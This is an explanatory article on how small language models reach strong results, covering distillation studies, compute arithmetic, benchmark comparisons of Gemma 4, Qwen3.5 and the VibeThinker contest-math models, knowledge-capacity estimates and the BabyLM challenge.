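Comparing Gemma 1 with Gemma 2 can't isolate the effect of distillation, because Google also changed the network's design. For a controlled test, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model twice on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once to match the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, which the report does not name, compared with 60.3 for the other.

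Google also measured the perplexity of smaller students on held-out text. Lower is better.

| Training | 200 million parameters | 400 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| With a 7-billion-parameter teacher | 21 | 17 | 15 |

On this measure, a 400-million-parameter model trained with a teacher matched a 1-billion-parameter model trained without one, to the nearest whole number, despite having 60% fewer parameters.

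Both 2-billion-parameter models were trained on the same amount of text, but the one with a teacher took more compute. Training the student took about 6 × 10^21 operations, and running the 7-billion-parameter teacher on all 500 billion tokens took another 2 × 7 billion × 500 billion, or 7 × 10^21. The same total compute could have trained the model without a teacher on roughly twice as much text.

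Training on more text would probably have helped less than using the teacher did. Under either version of the scaling law for ordinary training, going from 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.02 to 0.04, while the perplexities in the table correspond to a fall of about 0.1. Running an existing teacher therefore looks like a better use of compute than adding text, though this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

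### When a teacher saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when the cost of a teacher is worth paying. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss, L_S:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

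L_T is the teacher's loss on ordinary text, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on with the teacher. L₀ is the loss the student would reach after training on D tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are fitted constants. The last factor has almost the same form as the ordinary scaling law. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

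The teacher's size and training text affect the formula only through its loss, L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss. The middle factor accounts for the "capacity gap", where improving the teacher past a certain point makes the student worse because the student can no longer match the teacher's predictions. This may partly explain why some small students do better with weaker teachers when learning from written solutions.

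The total compute has three parts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T.

The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher, which has N_T parameters and was trained on D_T tokens. In Google's experiment the first two are about 6 × 10^21 and 7 × 10^21 FLOPs. If the 7-billion-parameter teacher had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the third would be 5.9 × 10^21. The total, 1.9 × 10^22, would be enough to train the student alone on about 1.6 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as were used in the experiment.

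Busbridge and colleagues found that if the compute budget includes training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss. A teacher saves compute only if it already exists or has other uses. Ten students trained on the same stored probabilities could split the second and third parts, which would reduce the compute for each from 1.9 × 10^22 to about 7.3 × 10^21 operations. Meta and Google are in roughly this position, as they also release their larger models as products.

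Even when a teacher model is already available, ordinary training catches up with learning from it given enough text or compute, and it catches up sooner for smaller students. The formula is based on runs of at most 512 billion tokens, so it doesn't show whether a teacher still helps a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 9 trillion.

If Busbridge and colleagues are right, the total compute used to develop a distilled model, including the training of its large teacher, could instead train the small model alone to at least as low a loss. The large model would then be convenient but not necessary, at least for predicting text. It could still matter in practice when text runs short. Google wrote that it used distillation partly to simulate training on more tokens than it had. The formula also covers only the average loss on English web text, not the ability to solve hard problems. On those problems,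 DeepSeek and Alibaba found that small models gained much more from a teacher than from reinforcement learning.

### Teachers no stronger than their students

The assumption that a teacher has to be larger or better than its student also turns out to be wrong. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had seen 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student minimized a mixture of two losses:

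loss = (1 − α) × loss on the text + α × loss against the teacher.

Lu and Liu tried six values of α for every teacher and kept the best. Weak teachers worked best with a low α, so the student learned mostly from the text. The table shows how much each teacher improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, as a percentage of its accuracy without a teacher, which was about 40%.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
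|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

A teacher with less than half the student's parameters and 60% of its training text raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%. A teacher identical to the student except for its random starting point raised it by 1.5%. The 8-billion-parameter teacher helped most after training on 30 billion tokens and less after 300 billion, even though it was a better model by then.

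The smallest of these gains may not be real. A relative improvement of 1.3% on a score of 40% is only half a point, and picking the best of six mixtures would tend to produce a small gain even with a useless teacher. Perplexity results on text unlike the training data are smoother and more convincing. The identical teacher improved perplexity by 3.5%, and the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher improved it by 4.4% after 300 billion tokens.

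The experiment kept the student's training text fixed and did not count the compute used to train the teacher. One of the two teachers that produced the most accurate students had 1.7 billion parameters, the same as the student, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It scored 43.2%, while its student scored about 41.8%. Anyone who had trained that teacher would already have a better model of the same size. Lu and Liu's finding therefore fits with Busbridge and colleagues' result on compute. It also weakens the idea that a small model needs a larger one to learn from, since some of the benefit comes from having a list of probabilities as the target.

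### Why facts benefit less than reasoning

phi-4 did far better on reasoning than on obscure facts, partly because of its size and partly because of its training text. The way a student learns from its teacher may be another cause. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, compared distillation at two points in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. When the model began with random parameters, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and the recall of facts. When it had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and was going through a further 60 billion of selected text, distillation still improved reasoning. But no setting matched ordinary training on factual recall.

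The explanation is that the teacher is least certain about the facts the student still has to learn. He and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by how uncertain a 7-billion-parameter teacher was about them. After training on 4 trillion tokens, the student correctly answered 67% of the questions in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where the teacher was least certain.

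In the coffee example, the text pushed "mug" up by 0.80, but the teacher pushed it up by only 0.10 because it gave the word a probability of 0.30. This weaker push would be a disadvantage if the missing word were a name or a date with only one right answer. For the most uncertain facts, a mixture that gave equal weight to the text and the teacher pushed the right answer only half as hard as ordinary training did, because the teacher's half contributed almost nothing.

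He and colleagues then used the teacher only for tokens where it was confident, and ordinary training for the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores were 71% higher than with ordinary training, while factual recall was 1 percentage point lower. After post-training, reasoning was still 32% higher and the gap in recall had closed. Evidently, some of the factual weakness of distilled models can be avoided without adding parameters.

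Gemma 2 fits this account. Google used the teacher from the start of pre-training, and Gemma 2 2B scored 60.4% on TriviaQA, up from 53.2% for Gemma 1 2B, despite training on a third less text.

### Gemma 4: "10x less parameters"

Google's newest small models write reasoning traces. Google DeepMind says in its technical report that the smallest, Gemma 4 E2B, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with "10x less parameters". The "E" stands for "effective". Google DeepMind's model card lists 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total, which makes E2B about 5 times smaller than Gemma 3 27B by total parameters. Most of the difference between the two counts lies in tables that hold a separate set of numbers for every token at every layer. The model looks these numbers up instead of multiplying by them, so they take up storage but need hardly any arithmetic. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement stresses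 the savings in memory and battery life.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 27 billion | 5.1 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion | 25.2 billion |
| Effective or active parameters | 27 billion | 2.3 billion | 4.5 billion | 12 billion | 3.8 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
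| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 70.7 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 |

E2B scores well above Gemma 3 27B in mathematics and programming but below it on the two versions of MMLU, which depend more on knowledge. The comparison favors E2B because Gemma 3 27B answered without a reasoning trace, so E2B's lead on AIME 2026 reflects extra compute at answering time as well as better training.

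The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts that uses 3.8 billion parameters for each token, slightly fewer than E4B's 4.5 billion effective parameters. Yet it scores 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 46 points higher on AIME. The two models may have had different amounts of training, but a gap this wide suggests that a model's stored parameters matter even if it uses only a small share of them for each token.

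### Does Qwen3.5-9B beat a model 13 times its size?

The best-known small-model claim of 2026 is that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B beats gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The usual evidence is GPQA Diamond, on which Qwen's model card lists 81.7 for Qwen3.5-9B and 80.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Some reports made the lead look like 10 points by giving gpt-oss-120b's score as 71.5, which is the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 80.1 for the 120b at its highest reasoning effort, 73.1 at medium and 67.1 at low, so Qwen compared its model with gpt-oss-120b at its best.

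| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 76.2 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic subjects | 79.1 | 82.5 | 74.8 | 80.8 |
| SuperGPQA | specialist knowledge in many fields | 52.9 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning about long documents | 57.0 | 63.0 | 30.7 | 50.7 |
| IFBench | following unfamiliar instructions | 59.2 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
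| HMMT, February 2025 | contest mathematics | 74.0 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | contest mathematics | 76.8 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 55.8 | 65.6 | 74.6 | 82.7 |
| OJBench | contest programming | 24.1 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 41.5 |

The GPQA lead is only about three questions, which could easily be due to chance. The lead on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, is more reliable, and the one on long documents is large. But gpt-oss-120b scores about 7 points higher on both mathematics contests and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Even gpt-oss-20b beats Qwen3.5-9B at programming. OpenAI released its models before the November 2025 contest, so they can't have been trained on its problems.

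Qwen3.5-9B beats gpt-oss-120b on 14 of the 22 language tests for which Qwen's model card lists scores for both. Its win on MMMLU is doubtful, because Qwen reports 81.2 for its own model and 78.2 for gpt-oss-120b, while OpenAI reports 81.3 for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model can fairly be described as about as good overall, better with long documents and worse at contest mathematics and programming.

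The "13 times" figure compares total parameters, 116.8 billion for gpt-oss-120b and 9 billion for Qwen3.5-9B. But gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 128 experts and sends each token through only four of them, so the model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.5-9B uses all 9 billion, so it does about 1.75 times as much arithmetic as gpt-oss-120b for each token it writes.

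The gap in memory is also smaller than 13 to 1, at about 3.6 to 1. OpenAI stores most of its model's parameters in just over 4 bits each, so the model takes about 65 gigabytes. Qwen3.5-9B takes 18 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Compressing Qwen3.5-9B the same way would restore most of the difference but might lower its scores.

Gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-9B may have used about the same training compute. OpenAI reports 2.1 million GPU hours for gpt-oss-120b, which is about 1.8 × 10^24 operations at the speed phi-4's chips reached. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-9B on as much text as Qwen3, its pre-training took 6 × 9 billion × 36 trillion, or 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Both estimates are rough, but nothing suggests that Qwen3.5-9B used only a thirteenth of the compute.

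Calling gpt-oss-120b a 5-billion-parameter model would be just as misleading. Comparing models from one developer is a cleaner way to find out what 13 times more parameters can add. The table combines both Qwen cards, the second of which is for the larger models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 76.2 | 79.1 | 52.9 |
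| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 81.7 | 82.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 85.5 | 86.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 84.2 | 85.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 86.6 | 86.7 | 67.1 |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has almost 14 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but uses nearly the same number for each token. It scores 4 to 5 points higher on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and 9 points higher on SuperGPQA. The 35-billion-parameter model also beats the 9B on all three tests, though it uses only a third as many parameters per token. Extra stored parameters therefore still help, most of all on SuperGPQA, which tests specialist knowledge. A newer small model from one company can still match an older large one from another, because differences in data and training can outweigh a gap of this size.

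Gemma 4 12B, the newest of the small models, is a third larger than Qwen3.5-9B. It scores 6 points higher on LiveCodeBench, but 3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 5 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

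## VibeThinker: competition mathematics with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo built its VibeThinker models mainly for contest mathematics and programming, whereas Google and Alibaba build their small models for general use. VibeThinker-1.5B, released in November 2025, scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the original DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters. VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026 and scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. Both models trail larger ones on graduate-level science questions. The developers concluded that reasoning can fit into few parameters but broad knowledge can't.

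### Varied solutions first, then the correct ones

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at reaching answers it could already reach occasionally. If so, a model should be able to solve as many problems as possible, however rarely, before reinforcement learning begins. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, fine-tuning therefore first teaches the model a wide range of solutions, and reinforcement learning then makes the correct ones more likely.

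The Weibo team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of Alibaba's mathematics models, on worked solutions and saved copies of it during training. A language model wrote test problems in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each subject, the team picked the copy with the highest pass@k, whereas most developers would pick the one with the highest pass@1. They then averaged the parameters of the four chosen copies into a single model.

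For reinforcement learning, the team used the same comparison within groups of attempts as DeepSeek, but multiplied each advantage by a weight:

w = exp(−λ × D), where D = p × ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.5).

Here p is the share of attempts that are correct, and λ sets how strongly the weight varies. If half the attempts are correct, D is 0 and the weight is 1. If λ is 1 and 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the weight is 0.88, which lowers each correct attempt's advantage from 1.73 to 1.52. With the same λ, if only one of the 16 is correct, the weight is 0.63 and its advantage falls from 3.87 to 2.45.

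The team reasons that a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. But the formula also reduces how much the model learns from a rare success on a hard problem, and Kim and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning already tends to make such successes rarer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026) kept this outline for the larger model but started from a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of data, then on a harder selection containing only reasoning traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least three-quarters of its attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science, in that order.

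Training on one subject can erase skills learned in another, so the team collected correct solutions from all three stages and fine-tuned one model on them. They prioritized those to which the model still assigned a low probability. A final round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow detailed instructions, and it scored 93.4% on IFEval, compared with 63.0% for the much larger phi-4.

The original solutions for fine-tuning came largely from other models. Xu and colleagues used unnamed "strong teacher models" to write several solutions to each problem. When a problem had no known answer, they treated the teachers' most common answer as correct. For VibeThinker-1.5B, the team used mostly public datasets, also unnamed, and some private synthetic data. Many public collections of long reasoning traces at the time came from DeepSeek-R1, so VibeThinker-1.5B may have been trained on output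 from DeepSeek-R1, which it later beat.

It is unclear how much the method itself contributed. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that the 3B model's developers did not run controlled ablations for every stage. Good solutions from strong teacher models might account for much of the result.

### What the $7,800 covers

The Hugging Face download page for *VibeThinker 1.5B* lists a "total training cost" of $7,800. That figure covers only post-training, which took about 3,900 GPU hours of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at a rental price of $2 per hour. It excludes pre-training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and training and running whatever models wrote the solutions.

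Pre-training took far more compute. Alibaba trained its general Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, then trained the mathematics version on over 1 trillion more. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations (6 × 1.5 billion × 19 trillion). At the speed that phi-4's chips reached, this would take around 200,000 GPU hours and cost about $400,000, about 50 times the quoted figure. Alibaba also used a 72-billion-parameter model to write some of the mathematical text.

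*Tiny Model, Big Logic* compares the $7,800 with $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is fair in that both figures leave out pre-training, but DeepSeek had to develop R1's long reasoning through reinforcement learning, while Weibo could start from solutions that already contained such reasoning.

VibeThinker-1.5B took only about half of GPT-3's training compute, so it is strong evidence that a model can reach R1's level in contest mathematics with few parameters and modest training compute of its own. It is much weaker evidence that total development compute can be modest. If R1 was among the teachers, that total includes at least 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 20 times what VibeThinker-1.5B itself needed.

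Raschka notes that Weibo has not published the GPU hours or cost for VibeThinker-3B. Its base model was a general Qwen2.5 model trained further on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, for a total of about 23.5 trillion. That suggests training the base model took roughly 6 × 3 billion × 23.5 trillion, or 4.2 × 10^23, operations, about a third more than GPT-3 took.

### Scores against much larger models

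The table gives VibeThinker-1.5B's results as its developers report them, along with those of its base model and some larger reasoning models. LiveCodeBench v5 has 279 programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base model) | 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 48.3 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 33.2 | 40.1 |
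| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 80.3 | 74.4 | 50.4 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14.7 billion | 74.6 | 63.1 | 43.8 | 53.8 | 67.1 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | not disclosed | 79.6 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 65.9 | 71.5 |

VibeThinker-1.5B beats R1 on all three mathematics contests, but its lead on AIME 2025 is little more than one problem out of 30. The team averaged results over 64 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck in individual answers, but the lead could still depend on which problems the contest included. R1 was also ten months old when VibeThinker-1.5B was released. DeepSeek had updated R1 in May 2025 without changing its size, and the new version scored 87.5% on AIME 2025.

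VibeThinker-1.5B trails R1 by 10 points in programming and by 25 on GPQA Diamond. Its developers attribute the programming gap to the base model, which was trained on little code. The base model scored 16.4% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, so part of VibeThinker's gain probably came only from learning to give one. The developers also list a GPQA score of 15.9% for DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which scored 33.8% in DeepSeek's own tests.

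VibeThinker-3B's results are more impressive. It scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, 17 points higher than Gemma 4 12B, which has four times as many parameters. It scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 78.3%, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, scored 81.8%. The Decoder reports that VibeThinker-3B scored 80.2% on LiveCodeBench, higher than every other model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. But it scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, while several of the larger models scored above 80%. Raschka cautions that the scores for other models come from various reports and leaderboards, so small differences mean little.

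The developers also report 97.1% on AIME 2026 and 80.6% on IMO-AnswerBench. For these scores, the model writes 32 solutions to each problem, extracts five important claims from each, checks them, and chooses an answer according to how reliable its supporting claims seem. This takes more than 32 times as much compute as a single solution, so the scores without this procedure are a better measure of the model.

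Even a single solution can take a lot of compute. For problems harder than the Olympiad's, the model card on Hugging Face recommends allowing 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. A trace of 60,000 tokens takes 2 × 3 billion × 60,000, or 3.6 × 10^14, operations by the usual rule. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers that each represent a token with 2,048 numbers, so attention to earlier text adds about 2 × 36 × 2,048 × 60,000², or 5.3 × 10^14, for a total of 8.9 × 10^14. R1's average trace on contest problems took about 6.5 × 10^14 by the usual rule and somewhat more with attention. On its hardest problems, VibeThinker-3B therefore needs much less memory than R1 but not necessarily less arithmetic.

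### Could the models have seen the problems?

To limit contamination, VibeThinker-1.5B's developers removed training samples that shared ten words in a row with a test question. They also point out that Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the 2025 contests, so its pre-training data couldn't have included those problems. For the same reason, the contamination that researchers have found in Qwen2.5 models on older tests is less of a concern for the 2025 contests.

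However, the argument from dates does not cover the fine-tuning data. Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B nine months after AIME 2025, when the problems and their solutions were already widely available online, and VibeThinker-3B four months after AIME 2026. For these contests, the main protection against contamination was the search for shared words.

Other evidence counts against simple memorization. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 6 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while R1 scored 10 points lower. A model that had memorized the older contest should have dropped more than R1 did, unless it had memorized both. Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on programming contests that the website LeetCode held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Of its 128 first submissions, 123 passed, or 96.1%. Leaked solutions probably don't explain that result, since the contests ended only two weeks before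 the developers published their report. New contest problems often resemble old ones, though, which is also a concern with phi-4's results on the AMC papers.

Independent users' reports are informal and mixed. One commenter on the Hugging Face page for *Tiny Model, Big Logic* found that VibeThinker-1.5B wrote algorithms very well for its size. Others tried ordinary conversation and called the model obviously overfitted. The developers replied that they had trained it for mathematics and code and did not recommend it for chat. The poor conversation shows how narrow the model is, but does not by itself indicate that it memorized contest problems.

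VibeThinker-3B seems less narrow. One user asked a compressed copy where a strawberry would be after someone turned the cup holding it upside down on a table and then put the cup in a microwave. It correctly answered that the strawberry would still be on the table. The puzzle is well known, so the model may have seen it before. According to the model card, the developers did not train VibeThinker-3B to use tools or act as a programming agent, and they suggest larger models for questions that need broad knowledge.

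### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

VibeThinker-1.5B's developers expected in one passage that better methods would fix its weakness on GPQA, but suggested in another that small models might be inherently limited. By the time of the 3B model, they had settled on the second view, which Xu and colleagues call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. It holds that reasoning with checkable answers relies on a fairly small set of reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, keeping track of constraints and correcting mistakes, while broad knowledge consists of a huge number of separate facts and concepts that each take up space in the model. Xu and colleagues do not claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a large general one.

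GPQA is weak evidence for this hypothesis. VibeThinker's score rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when its size only doubled, and the developers also changed the base model and added science training. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scores 76.2%, so much of VibeThinker's gap seems to come from its training rather than its size.

A more direct test is to measure how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Because the researchers knew how many options each attribute had, they could calculate how much information a biography contained. With 200 possible birthplaces, for instance, a person's birthplace contains log₂(200), or 7.6, bits. The six attributes together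 contain 47.6 bits per person.

Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after around 1,000 exposures to each fact. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model can store 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is enough for the biographies of about 126 million people at 47.6 bits each, not counting their names. With only 100 exposures to each fact, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter, which would halve the number of biographies. A model with a trillion parameters could store over 300 times as much as VibeThinker-3B. Mixture-of-experts models stored nearly as much as dense models of the same total size, which helps explain why a model's total parameter count matters even when it uses few of its parameters for each token.

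*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) reports a later, higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give a 3-billion-parameter model a capacity of 10.8 billion bits. The estimate comes from models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. But repeating a random string is a different task from answering a question about a fact, so the lower estimate is probably the better guide to usable knowledge.

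Both estimates imply that small models could store far more facts than they seem to. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, would be more than enough for English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. By the same measure, Google's Gemma 3 4B could store 8 billion bits. Yet it correctly answers only 4.0% of the questions in SimpleQA, most of which come from Wikipedia. Real models also use parameters for grammar, programming and everything else they do, and obscure facts rarely appear in training text often enough for a model to learn them.

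Comparing models from the same family shows how much extra size helps. The table uses figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. The HMMT figures come from Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | Total parameters | Mathematics | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 75.6 (MATH) | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 89.0 (MATH) | 10.0 |
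| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 76.7 (HMMT, February 2025) | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 90.0 (HMMT, February 2025) | 16.8 |

These figures offer little support for the hypothesis that reasoning benefits less from extra parameters than recall does. The smaller Gemma model gets 85% of the larger one's score in mathematics and only 40% of its score on facts, but scores can't rise above 100%, which limits the larger model's possible lead on an easier test. The odds of a right answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) give a fairer comparison. From the smaller to the larger Gemma model, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6 in mathematics and 2.7 on facts. For gpt-oss, the factors are 2.7 and 2.8, although OpenAI reports almost equal scores for the two models on AIME 2025, so the larger model's advantage in mathematics varies between contests. The larger Qwen3.5 models' lead on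 SuperGPQA doesn't show whether reasoning or recall benefits more, because that test mixes the two.

Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from training that leaves a model's size unchanged. Post-training raised VibeThinker-1.5B's AIME 2025 score from 4.3% to 74.4%. Microsoft's Phi models had likewise improved far more in mathematics than in recalling facts. A model can work out an answer over thousands of tokens, but it can't use reasoning to recover a fact it never stored, such as the result of an obscure by-election.

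The two kinds of ability probably differ because contest mathematics draws on a limited set of recurring theorems and techniques. Checkable answers probably don't explain the difference, since SimpleQA's answers are easy to check too. VibeThinker's base models had learned these theorems and techniques from an enormous amount of text before Weibo began its own training. The results show that 3 billion parameters can hold the knowledge needed for contest mathematics and the skill to use it, but not that they would be enough for reasoning in medicine or law, which draws on many more facts.

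### Looking facts up

If a small model can reason well but can't hold much knowledge, it could look facts up instead of storing them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 for a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for greater ability. It might not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognize the name and look up the date. Such a system would still need large amounts of stored information, but most of it could be kept in an ordinary database, which is much cheaper than model parameters.

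Small models do well when they are given the information they need. Gemma 3's developers also ran FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model can answer from a supplied document. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% and the 27-billion-parameter model 74.9%, a much smaller gap than on SimpleQA. Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat GPT-4o at listing authors' books when it had the relevant text, but did far worse from memory. There is a lower limit on size, though, since the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored only 36.4% on FACTS Grounding.

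These tests supply the right document, so they skip the hardest part of looking something up, which is detecting that a fact is missing. Suppose someone in La Paz, 3,600 meters above sea level, asks how long to boil dried beans. The usual answer is wrong there, because water boils at about 88°C and the beans take much longer to cook. The question doesn't mention altitude. A model that already associates La Paz with altitude, and altitude with boiling points, can check the details, but a model without those associations will probably find an ordinary recipe and repeat it.

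Searching again can fix some of these mistakes, but only if the model knows enough to judge the previous result. In an unfamiliar field, it might have to look up one concept to understand another, filling its limited context window with background that a larger model would already know. Karpathy accepts that a cognitive core would need some general knowledge for this reason. It is still unclear how much, and testing VibeThinker-3B as released can't answer the question because its developers did not train it to call a search tool.

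## Learning from little text: the BabyLM challenge and related experiments

VibeThinker-3B has few parameters, but its base model trained on about 23.5 trillion tokens. phi-1 needed only about 7 billion unique tokens, but larger models wrote or helped select that text. Whether a model can learn well from little text is a separate question from how many parameters it needs, and the answer depends on how much compute its developers put into that text.

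Since 2023, researchers have tested how well language models learn from little text in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest to train the best model on a fixed amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. The organizers chose these limits because people learn their first language from roughly that much. The Llama 3 models trained on more than 90,000 times as much text as the Strict track allows, counting 100 million words as about 160 million tokens.

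### Grammar from 100 million words

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants can use the organizers' collection, which is mostly transcribed speech, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, or choose their own text. Since 2025, they can train a model on at most 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats. This usually means ten passes over the text. The rules don't limit parameters or compute.

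Most of the tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to alternative texts. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". EWoK uses similar pairs to test basic knowledge of the world. Random guessing scores 50% on both. Entity Tracking describes objects moving in and out of boxes and gives five possible descriptions of what one box now contains. For (Super)GLUE, another group of tests, entrants first fine-tune the model on examples of each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

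The table shows average scores on the language tests in 2025, from Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*.

| Model | 100 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, ordinary training | 55.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner), best version | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| 2025 winner on these tests | 58.4 | 58.3 |

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next token, as ordinary language models are, and to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. No Strict entry in 2025 beat its best version, including the winner, a diffusion model that also learns by restoring hidden text. The Strict-Small winner that year was trained by hiding the tokens that were hardest for it to predict. Many entrants tried to arrange the training text in a helpful order, but changes to the training task or the network worked better.

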